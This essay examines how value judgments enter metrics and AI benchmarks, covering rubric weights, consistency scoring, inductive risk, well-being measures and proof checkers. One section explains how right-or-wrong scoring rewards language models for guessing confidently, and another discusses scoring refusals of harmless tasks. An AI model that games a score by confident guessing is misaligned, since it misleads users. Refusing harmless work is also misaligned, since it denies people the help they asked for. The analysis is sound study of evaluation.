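Many developers handle this with a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth some number of points. HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, is a prominent example. OpenAI had 262 physicians write its rubrics and weight each criterion by how important they thought it was. Weights are positive for things an answer should do and negative for things it shouldn't.

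Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained language models on such rubrics. For each criterion, a second model called a verifier decides whether the answer meets it. The reward is then

reward = (sum of the weights of all the criteria that the answer meets) / (sum of the positive weights)

so that an answer which does everything right and nothing wrong earns 1.

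Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever, and a physician's rubric gives 8 points for listing the signs that call for a doctor, 6 for a correct dose of medicine and 2 for being easy to read. It subtracts 4 points for mentioning rare and terrifying diseases. The positive weights add up to 16. One answer meets all three positive criteria but also mentions the rare diseases, so it earns (16 − 4)/16 = 0.75. Another is readable, lists the warning signs and leaves out the rare diseases, but it also omits the dose, so it earns 10/16, or about 0.63. Training on these scores would favour the first answer. If the physician had set the penalty at 8 instead of 4, the first answer would earn 0.5 and training would favour the second.

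The number of criteria also matters. If the physician split "easy to read" into short sentences, plain words and a clear order, and gave each 2 points, readability would count three times as much, even though no single weight had gone up.

A more accurate verifier would not settle any of this. Two experts checked 50 verdicts by one of the study's reference judges, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and found no mistakes. But even if a verifier always judges correctly whether an answer mentions rare diseases, that doesn't establish how bad it is to mention them. Plesner and colleagues' main finding is that cheap verifiers often work nearly as well as expensive ones. On average, one cheap verifier achieved 95% of the improvement that the best verifier in each comparison did. But they measured improvement with rubric scores too, so they took the weights for granted.

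Physicians are good people to ask about the rubric's scores because they know which omissions kill patients. They have less authority on how much a parent's peace of mind is worth compared with a complete answer, and a single number in the rubric has to reflect both judgments.

### One try or every try

The way a benchmark combines repeated attempts is also a kind of weighting. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers calculated several scores from the same answers.

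The single-try score is the share of all attempts that were right. The consistency score is much stricter. For each family, it is the chance that, if four of the six attempts at each variant were drawn at random, all sixteen would be right.

A model that makes one mistake in its 24 attempts at a family has a single-try score of 23/24, or 96%, for that family. Its consistency score is 33%, because only five of the fifteen ways to draw four attempts from the six at the question it once got wrong avoid the mistake.

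| Model | Single-try score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The two scores put the 18 models in much the same order. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon change places, but the differences between them are well within the margin of error, so that may be chance. The scores differ mainly in how far apart they put the models. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the first score and 29.4 points behind on the second. The size of the gap matters to a buyer deciding whether the better model is worth a higher price.

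Which score to use depends on the consequences of a mistake. A student who reads every answer can spot an odd one and ask again, so she might reasonably use the single-try score. A firm that uses a model to process thousands of invoices overnight, with nobody watching, has more reason to care about consistency. Kelly and colleagues have the second kind of use in mind when they argue that benchmarks should measure reliability.

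They also had to decide how to score refusals, and they counted them as failures because "we feel that models should not refuse" such harmless tasks. If they had counted refusals and other missing answers as correct, Claude Opus 5.5 would have risen from 63.0% to 67.4%, and Claude Fable 5.2 would have overtaken GPT-6.1 Terra. Their choice is a value judgment, though an easy one to accept, since few people would want a model to refuse to count mugs. The researchers deserve credit for labelling it as a value judgment and publishing the alternative figures.

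### Whether explicit weights are an advantage

Defenders of metrics can answer much of this by pointing out that people who decide by judgment also trade one good against another, but do it in their heads. A manager who prefers assistant B has acted as though resolution had a weight below 0.6, and her colleagues may never find out why. If she has to write the weight down, they can object to it, try a different one and see whether the decision changes.

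The cases above support this reply. Resources for the Future could rebut the EPA point by point because the agency had published its figures and its reasons. The EPA's analysis gives every total at two discount rates, so a reader who rejects one rate can use the other. If an official had approved the turbine rule on instinct, critics would have had much less to examine and dispute.

But defenders who give this reply accept that the weights are value judgments, so they are not defending the belief that metrics are free of them. They claim that it is easier to hold someone to account for the weights, which is often true, though less often than they suggest.

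Colleagues can partly work out a judge's weights by asking for her reasons and looking at her choices. Suppose the manager who chose B over A is then offered A or a fourth assistant, which resolves 80% of requests and satisfies 78% of customers. If she takes A and is weighing the two figures consistently, her weight on resolution must lie between about 0.44 and 0.6. The reward models used in RLHF learn from people's choices in a similar way, but what they learn is spread over a huge number of parameters, and nobody can read it off as a weight.

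Publishing weights also doesn't mean that anyone will examine them. HealthBench has 5,000 tasks, and tasks averaged 11.6 criteria in a sample that Plesner and colleagues used to estimate costs. That suggests about 58,000 weights. A critic can dispute any of them, but hardly anyone could review them all, and a developer who reports a single average score gives readers little reason to look at the weights.

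More basically, some people reject the idea of a weight altogether. Espeland and Stevens point out that there are political stakes in calling something incommensurable, meaning that it cannot be put on a common scale with other things. If a planned reservoir would flood a family's burial ground, the family may think that anyone who puts a price on the graves, however high, misunderstands what they are. An analyst can enter a figure that the family rejects, or leave the graves out, which gives them a weight of zero. A government that takes the family's view seriously has to deal with the graves outside the calculation, for instance by ruling out some sites before anyone compares costs. American law treats clean air similarly by forbidding the EPA to consider costs when it sets national limits.

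## Setting the cost of errors

A metric can count the right things and weight them sensibly but still be wrong about a particular case, so its designer also has to decide which mistakes to risk. Emergency departments treat many people as possible heart attack patients so that they miss as few real heart attacks as possible. Criminal courts, by contrast, let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent ones. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, uses these cases to show that the same chance of error can justify different decisions when the consequences differ. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim *inductive risk*.

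### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid decisions of this kind:

1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so accepting one always carries some risk of error.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
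4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgments as scientists.

Rudner thought earlier arguments for this conclusion were too weak. People had pointed out that scientists choose their topics according to their values and that they have personal preferences. Defenders of value-free science could reply that scientists choose a topic before the research begins, and that a good scientist keeps her preferences out of her work. But deciding whether the evidence is sufficient is part of the research.

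His example compares a drug that may contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that may be defective. Anyone would want to be surer about the drug. Suppose a manufacturer thinks a batch is good with probability *p*, and selling a bad batch is *L* times as bad as discarding a good one. Selling has the lower expected loss when (1 − *p*)*L* is less than *p*, or when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). If selling bad buckles is only as bad as discarding good ones, the manufacturer should sell when *p* is above 50%. If selling a poisonous drug is 999 times as bad as discarding a safe one, *p* must be above 99.9%.

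Testing can improve the estimate of *p*, but it can't show how much worse a poisoning is than a wasted batch. *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019) similarly argues that scientific enquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

Researchers make the same choice when they set a significance level. To test whether a chemical causes tumours, they compare exposed animals with unexposed ones and calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they found. With the common cut-off of 5%, about one harmless chemical in twenty will look harmful. A cut-off of 1% would reduce these false alarms, but researchers would miss more harmful chemicals. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook that says there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

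### Counting tumours in rat livers

Rudner wrote mainly about the final decision to accept a hypothesis. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas extends Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research, when scientists choose a method, record their data and interpret the results. Her main example concerns dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants.

In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats given one of three daily doses of dioxin. Regulators relied heavily on the number of liver tumours in the female rats. Pathologists re-examined the same liver slides in 1980 for the EPA and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and each review produced different numbers. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review could not agree on how to classify some of the slides, even with a new set of standards, so they decided by majority vote. Maine weakened its water-quality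 standards after that review.

A count of tumours in a dioxin study depends partly on how the pathologist classifies doubtful slides, even though it looks like a plain record of fact. If she calls them all cancerous, dioxin will probably look more dangerous than it is, and industry will pay for unnecessary regulation. If she calls none of them cancerous, it will probably look safer than it is, and the public will be exposed to more of it.

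The usual safeguard is to hide each animal's dose from the pathologist, so that the pathologist's leanings affect every group equally. This could not fully work here because the two higher doses caused other liver damage visible on the slides, and most of the borderline cases came from those doses.

The results also needed interpreting. The rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than the unexposed rats. This might mean that a small amount of dioxin is safe, or that the study was too small to detect a harm. Each group had only about 50 female rats. If the lowest dose gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, a group would have half an extra case on average, which is too few to detect. Regulators setting limits for millions of people have good reason to worry about an effect of that size. A larger study would help, but even a two-year study of 200 rats costs roughly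 $3 million.

Douglas thinks a pathologist's values should affect only how she handles doubt. They can't stand in for evidence, so she must not see a tumour because she would like stricter rules. This limit is sensible, but an outsider would find it hard to enforce, because the published count doesn't show whether she called a slide cancerous out of caution or because she wanted stricter rules.

### Reporting probabilities and accepting nothing

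In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) rejects Rudner's first premise. He thinks scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and let other people decide what to do.

Suppose a laboratory tests a sample of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. The probability that the whole batch is safe may then be high enough for a vet to inoculate pet monkeys, but not for a doctor to inoculate children. The laboratory can't suit both by accepting or rejecting the hypothesis that the batch is safe. If it applies the doctor's standard, the vet has to do without a vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. If it reports the probability instead, each can decide whether it is high enough for their purpose.

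Some metrics already work roughly like this. The hospital algorithm gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital chose the cut-offs for offering extra care.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, so she has still had to decide that her evidence was good enough. Douglas agrees, and says that estimates of error only push the value judgment back a level. Jeffrey answered Rudner that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any others, although he conceded that the objection was one of the weightiest against his view. Douglas missed this answer when she wrote that, as far as she knew, Rudner's critics had never addressed the point.

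Jeffrey seems to be right in principle. A skater can offer odds of four to one that the ice will hold without first accepting any hypothesis about her own confidence. But in practice, a published probability depends on many earlier decisions, and scientists can rarely put a reliable probability on each of them. Epidemiologists, for example, often rely on death certificates to learn the cause of death. Douglas points out that these are especially unreliable for some rare cancers, and that nobody knows the error rate well. An epidemiologist who uses the certificates has to treat them as good enough.

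Jeffrey admitted that his view did not resemble ordinary science. Physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching a probability to them.

Scientists can still move some way towards his ideal. For the rat livers, a table of how the seven pathologists voted on each slide would be more informative than a list of verdicts, which shows one tumour whether four of them saw it or all seven did.

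But many people who use a metric need a verdict. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Part of her case concerns how these scientists have to communicate their results. Suppose a flood forecaster can issue only a green, amber or red warning. To decide what chance of a flood warrants a red warning, the forecaster has to weigh the harm of a missed flood against the harm of a needless evacuation.

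### Following the profession's standards

The philosopher Isaac Levi replied to Rudner in 1960. He agreed that scientists accept hypotheses, but denied that they need to make a moral judgment each time. According to *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* (Audi, 1982), Levi argued that a person can accept a hypothesis without any practical aim in mind. He also argued that scientists commit themselves to their profession's rules of inference and then need to make no further value judgments. In a field with a 5% cut-off, for example, a researcher only has to check whether her result passes.

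Audi develops the reply by separating whether a hypothesis is scientifically acceptable from whether it is reasonable to act on it. A scientist could accept that a drug is not toxic but continue to test it and refuse to support its general use in the meantime. On this view, the standard for acceptance reflects only the aims of believing truths and avoiding errors, and moral considerations apply when somebody has to act.

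This is a fair description of much everyday science, and a shared standard does stop individual researchers from choosing whatever threshold they like. But the judgment is then made in choosing the standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that value judgments may be implicit in how a scientific community sets its standards. Audi allows that choosing between reasonable sets of standards might require moral considerations, but thinks nobody has shown that it does.

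Audi may well be right about research with no foreseeable use. An astronomer who chooses between a strict and a lenient cut-off is weighing missed discoveries against false ones, and neither error hurts anyone. But when regulators restrict a chemical only if a test passes the 5% cut-off, the evidence does not require 5% rather than 10%, and the choice affects people's health and livelihoods. That makes the choice value-laden by Ohnesorge's test.

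### Whether practical limits can refute an ideal

The value-free ideal is the view that moral and political values should play no part in gathering evidence or accepting conclusions. *Value-Free Ideal Is an Epistemic Ideal* (Sheykh Rezaee and Bikaraan-Behesht, 2023) argues that inductive risk does not refute it. The paper treats it as an ideal for gaining objective knowledge, so a critic would have to show that following it leads to worse knowledge. The scientists in Douglas's example have to accept more of one kind of error to reduce the other because they are short of money, time and animals. With far more rats, they could make both kinds of error rare, and their values would hardly matter.

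They compare this with experiments on people. Scientists would learn more about a poison by testing it on humans than on rats. Ethics rightly forbids this, because protecting people is more important than the conflicting ideal of gaining knowledge, but that doesn't show that the human experiment would be less informative.

They also note that nobody has shown that the pathologists' values affected their reading of the slides. The seven may have disagreed because they saw different things. This is a reasonable criticism of the dioxin case as historical evidence, but Douglas's main claim is about how scientists *should* handle doubt.

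The argument plausibly defends the ideal, but it does little to support the belief that metrics are free of value judgment, because that belief is about the numbers people actually use, which come from limited samples and imperfect tests. Studying more rats would not remove every trade-off, because a larger study would also produce more borderline slides. Until pathologists had a better way to recognise a tumour, they would still have to decide how to count the doubtful cases.

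### What a wrong answer costs a language model

AI developers face the same problem when they score a model that could admit it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) links this problem to hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models sometimes produce. In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

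Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Even if the text contained no errors, it would mention many facts too rarely for a model to learn them reliably. But that doesn't explain why a model guesses when it could say "I don't know". They blame the guessing on the way developers score answers.

Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −*c*. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

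*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

Answering is better than saying "I don't know" when *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) is above 0, which happens when *p* is above *c*/(1 + *c*). This is the manufacturer's rule for selling a batch, with *c* in place of *L*.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (*c*) | Confidence above which answering pays | Expected score for answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
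| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

(Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their own formula gives 3.)

Plain accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, has no penalty for wrong answers (*c* = 0). A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know." Suppose two models can each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The second guesses, gets 6 more right and 24 wrong, and scores 76. If *c* were 1, the second model would score 52. The first model scores higher whenever *c* is above 0.25.

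Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine, SWE-bench, checks whether a model's changes to software pass a set of tests. The tenth, WildBench, used a ten-point scale, but the researchers suspect that an admission of ignorance could still score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts.

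Accuracy sets the penalty for a wrong answer at zero, so a confident falsehood scores no worse than saying nothing. It looks neutral because nobody has to enter that zero. A zero penalty can be reasonable for a mathematician who runs every attempted proof through a proof checker, since a wrong proof then does little harm, but a wrong answer about a drug dose could seriously harm the patient who asked.

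The derivation shows which answers earn the highest score. It cannot show how much real models guess for this reason, because that depends on how hard their developers try to raise their benchmark scores.

### Publishing the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold in their instructions. A question might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, and state the penalty for a mistake. Some human exams, such as India's JEE and formerly the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want to change the main benchmarks, because a few hallucination tests would do little if all the others still rewarded guessing.

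"Why Language Models Hallucinate" says that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm of a mistake, but calls this "impractical" because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. It argues that stating the thresholds would support "objective grading" even if they were "somewhat arbitrary or even random". The grading would be objective in the sense that it follows a stated rule, but the penalty would still involve a value judgment, since a penalty of 9 means that one wrong answer cancels nine right ones.

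Publishing the penalty makes the judgment visible, and it can also let users set their own standard. If a benchmark used many different confidence thresholds, developers would have a reason to train models to follow whichever one they were given. A hospital could then ask for answers only above 99% confidence, while someone writing a pub quiz could accept 30%. This is close to what Jeffrey wanted for the doctor and the vet, because the developer would not have to choose one standard for both.

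Ranking the models can also require a value judgment. If one model has the best score at every threshold, as Kalai and colleagues think is possible, the choice of threshold doesn't affect which model ranks first. But if one model does better with low penalties and another with high ones, anyone who ranks them by a single overall score has to give some penalties more weight than others. A fixed penalty also treats all wrong answers alike, so a model loses as many points for a wrong birthday as for recommending a lethal dose. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme has this limitation.

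Some benchmarks, such as *Humanity's First Exam*, still use plain right-or-wrong scoring. This matters little for an exam question about coffee mugs in a picture, since a user can look and check. A benchmark of drug doses with the same scoring would reward a model for guessing.

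## Whether the value judgment can be separated from the measurement

A defender of neutral metrics can accept that people's values shape the choice of the proxy, the weights and the penalty for a wrong answer, and still deny that those choices are part of the measurement. On this view, the number a metric produces is a plain fact, so the hospital may have been wrong to care about cost, but the algorithm predicted cost well.

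### Values in the question, facts in the answer

This defence goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing an essay he wrote in 1917, lists four stages at which values can affect science: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting an answer and applying the results. Hardly anyone objects to values in the first and last stages. A government may study child poverty because it thinks poor children deserve help, and it may respond with free school meals or with tax cuts. The defence requires only that values not affect the two middle stages, so that a statistician who cared nothing for poor children would count the same number of them as one who cared a great deal.

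In 1961 the philosopher Ernest Nagel made the idea more exact by distinguishing appraising from estimating, as Alexandrova explains. To appraise something is to endorse a standard and judge whether the thing meets it. To estimate is to judge how far the thing has the features the standard describes, without endorsing the standard. In Nagel's example of anaemia, a laboratory can report how far a patient's red blood cell count falls below a stated level, and even someone who believed anaemia was good for the soul could accept the report.

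Alexandrova turns this into a method for rewriting value-laden claims as conditional ones of the form "if the target is defined this way, then this is what we found". For example, if being unemployed means (roughly) having no job, being available for one and having looked for one in the past four weeks, then 4.0% of the American labour force was unemployed in November 2026. Even an economist who thinks the definition is bad can accept this conditional claim.

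The best case for neutral metrics is to state every design choice as a condition, as in "If need means future cost, this patient is in the top 3%." Such a statement can be true and still recommend nothing. Using it to decide that the patient should get a nurse requires a further premise, that future cost is close enough to need. A hospital that hands out places by score has accepted this premise, even if nobody there has said so.

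### Thick concepts and mixed claims

People drop the "if" easily, partly because the words for social targets already express approval or disapproval. The philosopher Bernard Williams called concepts such as courage and kindness *thick* because they both describe and evaluate. Calling a firefighter brave, for example, gives some idea of what she did and praises her. "Good" and "right" are *thin* because they evaluate without describing much. Health, poverty and well-being are plausibly thick concepts too.

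The philosopher John Dupré thinks scientists can often translate thick words into neutral ones, but that the translation loses whatever made the finding matter to people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also thinks that many scientific statements, such as those about the charge of the electron, are value-free only because their truth doesn't matter to anyone, except out of curiosity. This second claim seems wrong. The mass of an asteroid on course for Earth would matter enormously, and it would still be free of value judgment, because the definition of mass doesn't depend on what is good for anyone.

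Alexandrova's notion of a mixed claim avoids this problem because it concerns definitions. A claim is mixed if and only if:

1. it is an empirical claim about a causal or statistical relation, and
2. the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgment.

Researchers can check, for example, whether long commutes are associated with lower well-being, but they first need a view of what well-being is. Psychologists have three main views: a balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings, satisfaction with one's life as a whole, and flourishing, which includes competence, relationships and a sense of meaning. Perfect data would not remove the need to choose among them, so this choice is separate from the problem of how much evidence to demand.

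The choice of what to measure limits what a study can find. A researcher who measures life satisfaction can't find that someone who complains constantly is doing well, and one who measures only feelings can't find that a tortured artist's life is going well, even if the artist firmly endorses it.

Some scientists answer that the measures are so closely correlated that the choice among them is only a matter of convenience. Alexandrova replies in *Can the science of well-being be value free?* with a 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, which found that high income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. A government that relied on life evaluation would have seen a stronger case for economic growth than one that relied on emotional well-being. Kahneman later helped show that happiness does keep rising with income for most people, which weakens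 this example. But correlated measures can still give different results in the cases that matter, as the hospital's cost and illness models did.

### Who fills in the "if"

Alexandrova thinks Nagel's strategy only moves the value judgment somewhere less suitable, because somebody still has to choose the definition that follows the "if". She considers three ways a follower of Nagel might avoid that choice.

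Scientists who adopt the definition used by the people they study, and report on "what our community calls well-being", still have to make a value judgment, because people in the same community disagree about what a good life is. The scientists could side with the majority or keep only what everyone agrees on, but they would have to defend either choice on grounds of value.

Scientists could instead report their results under every definition of well-being. But people have also understood it as knowledge of God or as a meditative state, besides the three definitions from psychology. No study can cover every view, so researchers would still have to judge which ones were plausible enough to include. The number of combinations also grows fast. An index with six design choices and three defensible options for each has 3⁶, or 729, possible versions.

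This objection shows only that a list of definitions can't be complete. An incomplete list can still be very useful, as the six American unemployment rates are.

The last option is for philosophers or elected politicians to set the standard and for scientists to apply it. Alexandrova replies that scientists would still make value choices throughout their work. A psychologist who defines well-being as authentic happiness has to decide what makes happiness authentic. A researcher who sees divorce only as a loss may interview people in the first few months afterwards, while one who also sees it as a chance to grow has reason to interview them again years later.

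Alexandrova accepts that it might be practical for a laboratory to employ an ethicist to answer such questions as they came up. Her deeper objection is that this would waste what scientists have learned about values from studying facts. Developmental psychologists, for instance, think attachment is crucial to a child's well-being because they know what growing up in institutions does to orphans.

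The point about recurring choices is a strong objection to the idea that a designer can settle the values once and then hand over to technicians. It is a weaker objection to the conditional, because each new choice can be added to the "if" clause, and a person can state the longer version without endorsing any of the choices. But people rarely publish sentences that long, so most readers never see the conditions.

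### Keeping the "if" without claiming neutrality

In *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, Holroyd argues that Alexandrova conflates the question of whether scientists should state their conclusions conditionally with the question of whether doing so would make science value-free. Holroyd thinks they should, but that science would still not be value-free.

His case for conditional conclusions is practical. An economist might find that people's self-identified social class predicts how much they save over their lives. If she reports only that class predicts saving, a colleague who defines class by occupation may build on her result without noticing that it doesn't apply. Writing "if class means self-identified class" prevents the mistake. It also encourages others to test the other definitions, which might help explain why class and saving are correlated.

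Holroyd also answers the complaint about wasted knowledge by saying that a scientist who writes a conditional conclusion can still argue, elsewhere in the same paper, that her definition is the best one. The philosopher David Ludwig argues that clarifying one contested term requires others that also need clarifying, without end. Holroyd replies that removing some hidden judgments is worthwhile even if nobody can remove them all, just as laws against theft are worth having although burglaries continue.

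The best reply left to Nagel, which Holroyd takes from the philosopher Uwe Peters, is that choosing a definition happens before science starts. Holroyd answers that scientists make these choices as part of their work, so it would be odd to say they make them in some other role. This dispute hardly matters for metrics, because a published unemployment rate depends on the four-week rule whether the official who chose it was doing science, politics or administration.

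Holroyd's combined position seems right. It gives defenders of neutral metrics a useful habit but does not support their claim of neutrality. Brown, in *For Values in Science*, describes a similar view of science in general, a near consensus among philosophers who work on the subject that the value-free ideal is untenable, although new defences still appear. One of the more recent defences, Stamenkovic's *Straightening the ‘value-laden turn’* (2024), asks scientists only to minimise the influence of outside values when they accept or reject claims, not to eliminate it.

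### A proof that a computer has checked

Mathematics is the hardest case for the view that metrics always involve values. A proof checker such as Lean reads a proof written as computer code and tests whether every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. People do have to confirm that the code states the theorem they had in mind, but that is a question about meaning rather than values. The result is factual, people agree on it, and it involves no moral judgment. The theorem itself states only what follows if the axioms hold.

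On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the famous Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down. It published a written proof and a Lean version. Three days later, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticised AI companies for using mathematical problems as a benchmark. They accepted that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", but objected that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

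The medallists also explain why solved problems used to be a good proxy for growing understanding. A person who solved a famous problem almost certainly had a new idea, which others would then discuss, simplify and eventually put in a textbook. If an AI system can produce solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, the number of solved problems can rise without much growth in what mathematicians understand.

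De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, describe the same split using two notions of proof. A *logical* proof is one that a mechanical procedure can check. An *intelligible* proof gives people ideas they can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. The two used to go together because no mathematician could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first understanding the main ideas. De Toffoli and Duede count a Lean proof as a real contribution because it secures certainty, but they don't think it solves a problem by itself, since a solution must also be intelligible.

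The two sides could therefore accept every Lean result and still disagree about whether a problem has been "solved". The medallists say that AI solves problems, but that solving them isn't the main goal. De Toffoli and Duede include the main goal in their definition of a solution, so they deny that a checked answer is a solution.

Mathematicians disagree about the goal of their work. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, describes a spectrum. At one end are people who mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means, and at the other are people who want to understand and see problems as the means. He thinks having both has been good for mathematics, and he didn't want to tell a large share of his colleagues, or himself, that their temperament was wrong.

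Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) presents two more critics. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but notes that mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand. He also thinks that discovering what is true has value even when nobody understands why. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, shares the medallists' view of what mathematics is for, but points out that universities have rewarded output for decades by counting papers and citations. He finds it strange to build such institutions and then blame machines for efficiently producing what those institutions reward.

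Nagel's defenders could say that this dispute has nothing to do with morals or politics, because understanding is a cognitive value like simplicity or scope. They would be partly right, since an argument about whether a short proof is more illuminating than a long one can stay within mathematics. But the medallists are also worried about students, credit for earlier work and whether people will still pass ideas on to each other. A company that chooses solved problems as its benchmark affects all of these, and no evidence from the checker requires that choice. By Ohnesorge's test, the choice is value-laden even though the checker's verdicts are not.

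Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, illustrates how much a proof checker's verdict leaves out. He credits the more than 700 papers that OpenAI released that October with "some tremendous ideas", but says that they are atrociously written, that they break mathematicians' rules about attribution, and that some are wrong. A proof checker could catch the wrong ones, but it could not make the others readable or add the missing credit.

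Weber and Nagel are right that a measurement can be free of value judgment, and a checked proof is one of the clearest examples. But the same example shows that this leaves largely open whether using the measurement as a goal is also free of value judgment.

### Objectivity with the values left in

Even if a metric for well-being or health can't be free of values, people may still want a way to tell trustworthy metrics from bad ones. Alexandrova looks for a way by asking what can go wrong, and names two dangers.

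*Imposition* happens when researchers apply a standard that the people they study have good reason to reject. Some economists have proposed measuring a nation's well-being by its citizens' average balance of positive over negative emotions. Citizens who think that a good society also needs kindness, trust or justice could reasonably reject this measure.

Objectivity laundering can begin with *inattention*, when researchers don't notice that they are making a value judgment. A British Treasury economist once told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" Anyone who believes that will see no reason to defend the method's assumptions.

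Alexandrova restates impartiality, a familiar safeguard, so that value-laden research can meet it. Once researchers have chosen their measures, methods and standard of evidence, their moral and political values should not affect whether they accept a result. This rule keeps the part of Weber's view that was right. Under it, a minister who has adopted an unemployment rate can't change the definition because the figure is embarrassing. But an official could apply a bad definition impartially, so the rule doesn't prevent imposition or inattention.

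Helen Longino offers a more social account. She thinks that background assumptions earn their place by surviving criticism from many points of view, and she sets four conditions for a community in which this can happen:

- people have places to publish criticism
- others respond to it and change their views
- everyone can appeal to shared public standards
- participants have equal intellectual authority

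Alexandrova agrees that open criticism matters but finds the account too general. The science of well-being already has many competing definitions, and researchers still often pick a measure because it is easy to use or their field has always used it. Critics can spend years on a questionnaire's statistical properties without asking whether it measures anything worth having.

She therefore adds three rules:

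1. Make the value judgments in the measure explicit, and acknowledge the alternatives.
2. Check whether the result stays the same under the competing values. If it does, nobody has to settle the disagreement.
3. If it doesn't, put the choice to the people concerned.

The second rule requires the fewest assumptions. A programme that makes children healthier, happier and closer to their friends counts as a success on all the main theories of well-being, so its designers don't have to say which theory is true.

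Alexandrova's main example for the third comes from Britain, where the Office for National Statistics asked the public between 2010 and 2012 whether its proposed list of measures gave a complete picture of well-being and whether the balance between subjective and objective ones was right. The resulting measure includes happiness and a sense of meaning as well as life expectancy and education. Alexandrova thinks it arguably passes her test, although she calls it "clunky and inelegant".

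The example is less convincing than she suggests. The online questionnaire was voluntary, so the people who answered it may have differed from those who didn't. The office also settled the experts' dispute largely by including as many items as it could. This avoids choosing between happiness and life expectancy until somebody wants a single score, which requires deciding how much weight to give each.

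Alexandrova's own proposal is more demanding. She wants small groups that bring together well-being scholars, the researchers who do the measuring, the officials who will use the results and a representative sample of those affected. Each group would have briefings and a trained moderator. She admits that this would be expensive and might not work. Even a successful meeting would show only that the standard had been chosen fairly. A fair procedure can still produce a bad standard, but it is better than choosing one without realizing it.

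### The rules applied to a reward for proofs

The proof checker makes a good test of these rules, because its verdicts are as neutral as a metric's can be. A developer who trains a model to prove theorems might use the simplest possible reward:

reward = 1 if the checker accepts the proof, and 0 if it does not

A reward based only on whether a proof is valid treats all valid proofs as equally good, whether they take one page or a million lines of code, and all theorems in the training set as equally worth proving. It also gives nothing to an incomplete proof, however good its central idea. De Toffoli and Duede mention the well-known case of the geometer William Thurston, who had a major insight about three-dimensional spaces but published incomplete proofs. Other mathematicians complained that this could block progress in the area. Their complaint is a reason to give incomplete proofs a reward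 of 0, but doing so is still a judgment about a trade-off.

The second rule is to check whether other values would change the result. Suppose experts also give each valid proof a rating *e*, from 0 to 1, for how well they can follow it. A developer who cares about understanding could set the reward for a valid proof at 1 + *ke*, where *k* is the extra reward for a fully intelligible proof. Model X proves 60 of 100 theorems, with an average rating of 0.2. Model Y proves 50, with an average of 0.8.

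- Total for X = 60(1 + 0.2*k*) = 60 + 12*k*
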